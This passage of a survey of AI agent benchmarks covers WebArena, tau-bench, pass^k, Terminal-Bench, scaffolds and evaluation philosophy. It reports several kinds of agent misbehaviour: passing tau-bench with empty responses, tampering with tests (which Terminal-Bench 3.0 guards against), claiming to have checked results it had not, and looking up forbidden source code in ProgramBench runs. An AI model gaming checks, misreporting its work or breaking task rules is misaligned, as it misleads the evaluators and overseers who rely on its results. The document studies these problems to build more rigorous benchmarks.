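WebShop also influenced work outside Princeton. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built a larger web environment at Carnegie Mellon University. The two projects share no authors, but the WebArena team thanks Yao for WebShop's raw Amazon product data. In their comparison of earlier environments, they credit WebShop with being interactive and checking results, but not with realism or variety, which they wanted to improve.

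WebArena consists of four working websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a management system for an online store. Agents can also use a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs in Docker containers, so the sites don't change between experiments. WebShop has only two kinds of action, searching and choosing, whereas a WebArena agent can click, type, scroll and switch between tabs.

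WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and a program checks the result of each attempt. In one task, the agent must post a question about whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the New York forum and contains the right words. For questions with a factual answer, the program compares the agent's text with the correct answer, and GPT-4 judges answers that could be worded in many ways. Unlike WebShop, WebArena gives no partial credit.

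The best agent, based on GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41% of the tasks. Five graduate students succeeded on 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. Writing out reasoning before each action raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 6.41% to 8.75%, a gain of about 19 tasks. A one-sentence instruction to stop if a task was impossible had about as large an effect on GPT-4. With it, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks, and its overall success rate fell to 11.70%.

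GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 templates and found only four for which it solved every version of the task.

### tau-bench: customers who answer back

A WebShop agent gets its whole instruction at the start and can't ask the customer anything. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of existing benchmarks, including WebShop. The paper comes from Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and three of its four authors (Yao, Noah Shinn and Narasimhan) had also worked on Reflexion, so its descent from WebShop is well documented.

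In tau-bench, the agent works for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a rulebook and a set of functions for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions and revealing information as the conversation goes on.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The rules allow only one return or exchange per order. The customer prefers whichever option saves more money but wants to hear both amounts, which are $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. The conversation can go many ways, but the correct result is always the same. The reward is

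r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages include the required information. Here the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention both figures.

This check is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but it misses some violations. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking for confirmation breaks the rules and still gets full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious gap in which tau-bench can count empty responses as successes. When the rules require the agent to refuse a request, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

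GPT-4o scored highest of the models in 2024, with 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues removed the rulebook to test whether the agents used it. GPT-4o's retail score fell only to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could do. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because the airline's baggage and refund rules are more arbitrary.

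The experiments also compared the group's earlier ReAct method, written out as text, with built-in *function calling*, in which developers train a model to produce commands in a fixed format. The best models did better with function calling. Agents still did better with ReAct than when they acted without writing thoughts, but giving a function-calling agent a "think" function didn't help. Yao and colleagues left out Reflexion because a real agent has only one chance to serve a customer, and they thought planning methods such as Tree of Thoughts might be too slow for a live conversation.

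Researchers still use a revised version of tau-bench in late 2026. It adds a third domain, phone support, where the agent must guide customers through steps on their own phones. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that the revised benchmark still includes tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct result, and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

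### pass^k: succeeding every time

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. For code, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is also how many of the hacking results were scored. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that *all* k attempts succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

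pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. There are C(8, 2) = 28 pairs of attempts, and C(6, 2) = 15 of these contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

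| k | At least one success (pass@k) | All successes (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 54% |
| 4 | 100% | 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The same record can thus look perfect or useless, depending on the measure.

On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 score, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was under 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Its actual score was evidently much higher, which means that it could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, which matters in practice because a company could give the agent the reliable tasks and keep people for the rest.

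### Terminal-Bench: a family resemblance to InterCode

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work in a Linux terminal, as InterCode's Bash environment did. Terminal-Bench's news page dates the first release to May 19, 2025. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a Docker container, a set of tests and a reference solution. InterCode tasks have nearly the same parts.

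Alex Shaw, who leads Terminal-Bench with Mike Merrill, traces its format to SWE-bench. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, he says the idea came from three months of work on a prize competition based on SWE-bench. He explains that the tasks in such a benchmark didn't need to be about GitHub, since an instruction, a container and a test script could describe almost anything people do on a computer. Merrill adds that agents of the time were bad at clicking through graphical menus but good at writing text.

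InterCode has a documented connection to Terminal-Bench through SWE-bench, but the evidence for a direct connection is weak. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, credits InterCode with having "anticipated this direction", which describes a resemblance and is not evidence of influence. The contributor list for the first Terminal-Bench includes a John Yang and names Ludwig Schmidt as an adviser. Schmidt also advises InterCode's John Yang at Stanford, so the contributor is probably the same person, but he may not have shaped the benchmark's design.

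Terminal-Bench tests what the agent has left in the container, so any method that works can pass, whereas InterCode compares outputs strictly. Terminal-Bench's launch post describes an early task in which the agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. The file used unusual units, and the agent looked for the peaks in the wrong places. Its results included impossible values, such as negative peak heights. The agent wrote that it was checking the results but didn't notice the problem. Tests on the numbers catch this kind of mistake regardless of what the agent claims.

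Good benchmarks still need maintenance. Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025, had 89 tasks, and 28 of them needed repairs within a year, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Some relied on outside software that had changed, as happened with InterCode's hacking puzzles. Others had limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, or tests that didn't match the instructions. The best score on the repaired version had reached 87.64% by October 2026, and the testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models (Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 2026).

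The next version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, has 74 harder tasks and separates strong models better.

| Tasks passed | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The highest score at its launch was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Version 3.0 also copies the agent's files to a separate container and runs the tests there, so that an agent can't pass by tampering with the tests.

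Terminal-Bench 4.0 mostly repairs 3.0. The team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every recent model solved them every time and two because their solutions had become public. It also gave every task an eight-hour limit, since a slow connection could otherwise make a capable model fail. Under the new version numbering, researchers must run their agents again when the first number changes, but only need to regrade old results when the second changes. When only the third changes, the old scores still hold.

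### The simple loop as a measuring instrument

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so evaluators who want to compare models keep the scaffold the same. Most use a loop similar to ReAct's.

Terminal-Bench has its own agent, Terminus, which can only send keystrokes to a terminal and read the screen. Its makers kept it simple so that it wouldn't favour one company's model. SWE-agent illustrates this risk. Yang and colleagues developed its interface with GPT-4 Turbo, which then resolved 12.47% of the issues, against 10.46% for Claude 3 Opus. Without the interface, Claude resolved more, 3.79% against 1.31%. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the current version of Terminus, Terminus 2, as "a ReAct-style loop" and uses it as the starting point for automated attempts to build a better agent.

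Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source toolkit, includes a standard agent named after ReAct. The agent runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until the model submits an answer. Here "ReAct" mainly refers to this loop, without the example thoughts in the original prompts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, uses similar agents with tools for running code. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to the results:

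p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the chance is 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one. METR's chart now appears in teaching material such as *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture that describes current practice as running hours-long expert tasks many times.

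Testing a model in a simple loop can underestimate what it could do with better tools, as SWE-agent's lead over the plain terminal and Palisade Research's results on InterCode's hacking puzzles showed. The gap persists with newer models. *Terminal Agents* cites a recent benchmark, WildClawBench, on which the choice of scaffold made an 18-point difference.

On some tests, though, the gap between scaffolds is now small. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 87.27% with Terminus 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 87.64%, also with Terminus 2. A better scaffold has little room to raise scores this close to the test's ceiling, so the gap may be larger on harder tasks.

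Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities need the best scaffold they can build, because an attacker can build one too. Comparing two models requires using the same scaffold for both, so a single score can't serve both purposes. Terminal-Bench 3.0's launch scores, for example, come from each company's own agent where one exists, so they compare products more than models.

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), who had earlier found that plain retries beat Reflexion on HumanEval, instead varied the model, scaffold and benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Using shared software, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Unexpectedly, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons, which would not have shown up if each model had been tested only at its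 highest setting.

### "The Second Half"

In April 2025 Yao, who had by then moved to OpenAI, published *The Second Half*, an essay about these changes. He argues that the first half of AI's history rewarded new training methods, and that benchmarks mattered mostly for showing that those methods worked. Now, he writes, a wide range of tasks can be solved with a single recipe that combines large-scale training on language, plenty of computation, and reinforcement learning for models that reason as they act. He concludes that from now on "evaluation becomes more important than training", because anyone can apply the recipe to a new benchmark, and the hard part is choosing one worth solving.

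The essay draws on Yao's experience with text games, which his early agents had to learn one at a time. He credits reasoning in language with making reinforcement learning generalise, because it lets an agent apply what it learned from text to new situations.

He calls the remaining difficulty the "utility problem". AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and passed law exams, but the economy had barely changed. He suspects that tests differ from real work in basic ways. In most tests, the agent gets an instruction and then works alone, whereas a worker can talk to the customer. Tests also treat tasks as independent, so an agent might start each of 500 tasks from nothing, while an employee does them in order and learns along the way.

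Later work on WebShop partly supports the claim about methods. Standard reinforcement learning produced most of the trained agents' improvement, and a year and a half of refinements added much less. Benchmark designers have begun to drop the two assumptions. Tau-bench had already added a customer, and newer coding tests, such as EvoCode-Bench, require agents to build on their own earlier work.

Yang agrees with much of this. In his interview with Snorkel AI, he argues that people's ability to steer and check agents is becoming the bottleneck. But his experience with ProgramBench suggests that realism can make a benchmark's scores less trustworthy, which is a problem for the essay's argument. His team at first allowed internet access, because programmers use it, but told the models not to look up the original source code. Nine language models then reviewed the logs and flagged up to 36% of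 the strong models' runs for doing so. The reviewers disagreed with each other 40 to 57% of the time. In one case they split five to four over whether a ban on GitHub also covered SourceForge, a similar site. Yang's team cut off internet access because nobody could have trusted the scores from the more realistic test.

Terminal-Bench 3.0, by contrast, lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to look for solutions. The team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective".

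Training and evaluation are also less separate than the essay suggests. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 additional training tasks along with SWE-bench, and Shaw notes that developers now use containers with tests for both purposes. A good test of this kind is also training material, and once developers train on it, it becomes a weaker measure of anything beyond performance on the test itself.
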